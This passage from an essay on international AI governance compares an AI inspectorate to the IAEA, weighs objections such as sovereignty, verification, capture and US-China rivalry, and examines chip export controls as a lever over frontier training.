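The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates inspection from punishment. Its inspectors check nuclear material and facilities, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The board's own penalties are limited to cutting off the agency's assistance and suspending membership rights. In September 2005 it found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006, fifteen months later. North Korea expelled the inspectors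 in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI inspectorate on this model would give states trustworthy evidence, which Australia lacked, but the United States or China could veto the punishment. A fifteen-month delay would also be longer than the interval between many generations of AI models.

### Objections and replies

Many governments would object to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, international inspectors visit private American chemical plants. An agency that certified national regulators would be less intrusive, because its staff would not need to enter a laboratory. A country also lacks full control of its own affairs without a treaty, as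 Australia learned in June.

Some critics doubt that anyone could verify a treaty, since software is easier to hide than a missile. This objection is much stronger for small training runs and research than for frontier models, which are trained in large data centres that are conspicuous because they need enormous amounts of power and cooling. A treaty limited to the largest runs would therefore be easier to verify but would prevent less.

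An agency that could stop any training run would have enormous power, and a single world laboratory would have even more. A government that captured either could block its rivals while continuing its own work. One remedy is to assign inspection, decisions and punishment to separate bodies, but this would slow every decision. I don't think there is a good remedy for the single laboratory, because its members would depend on the institution they were supposed to control.

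Competition is the most immediate obstacle. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

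Supporters of a treaty reply that competition is the reason to have one. Neither side will slow down alone, which is also why AI company employees asked the US government in July to support an international effort. Rivals have made such agreements before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But each side already knew roughly how many missiles the other had and what they could do. Governments know much less about each other's AI models, so a limit on training is a less realistic first step than an agreement to report incidents and share test methods, which would not require either side to give up a model.

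### The states that control chips

A few governments may already act as the missing level, because they decide who can buy the equipment that frontier training requires. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are a good point of control because they are detectable, countable and easy to withhold, and come from few suppliers.

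The United States uses this power regularly. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy is the H200, which requires an American licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, more of the world's computing power will be under American law.

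Judged by actual use, US export controls on chips are the strongest constraint that now operates across borders. They can prevent a foreign training run that no regulator could inspect. But the United States uses them to keep its lead over a rival, and a licence to buy chips doesn't depend on how safely the buyer trains its models. The controls also don't address the dangers from American developers, which can buy as many chips as they can afford. Australia has no say in these decisions.

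Using this power may also weaken it. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. Once China could make enough advanced chips itself, threatening to withhold them would do less to hold it to a treaty. China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November restrictions. China also controls exports of minerals that American industry needs, such as gallium and germanium.
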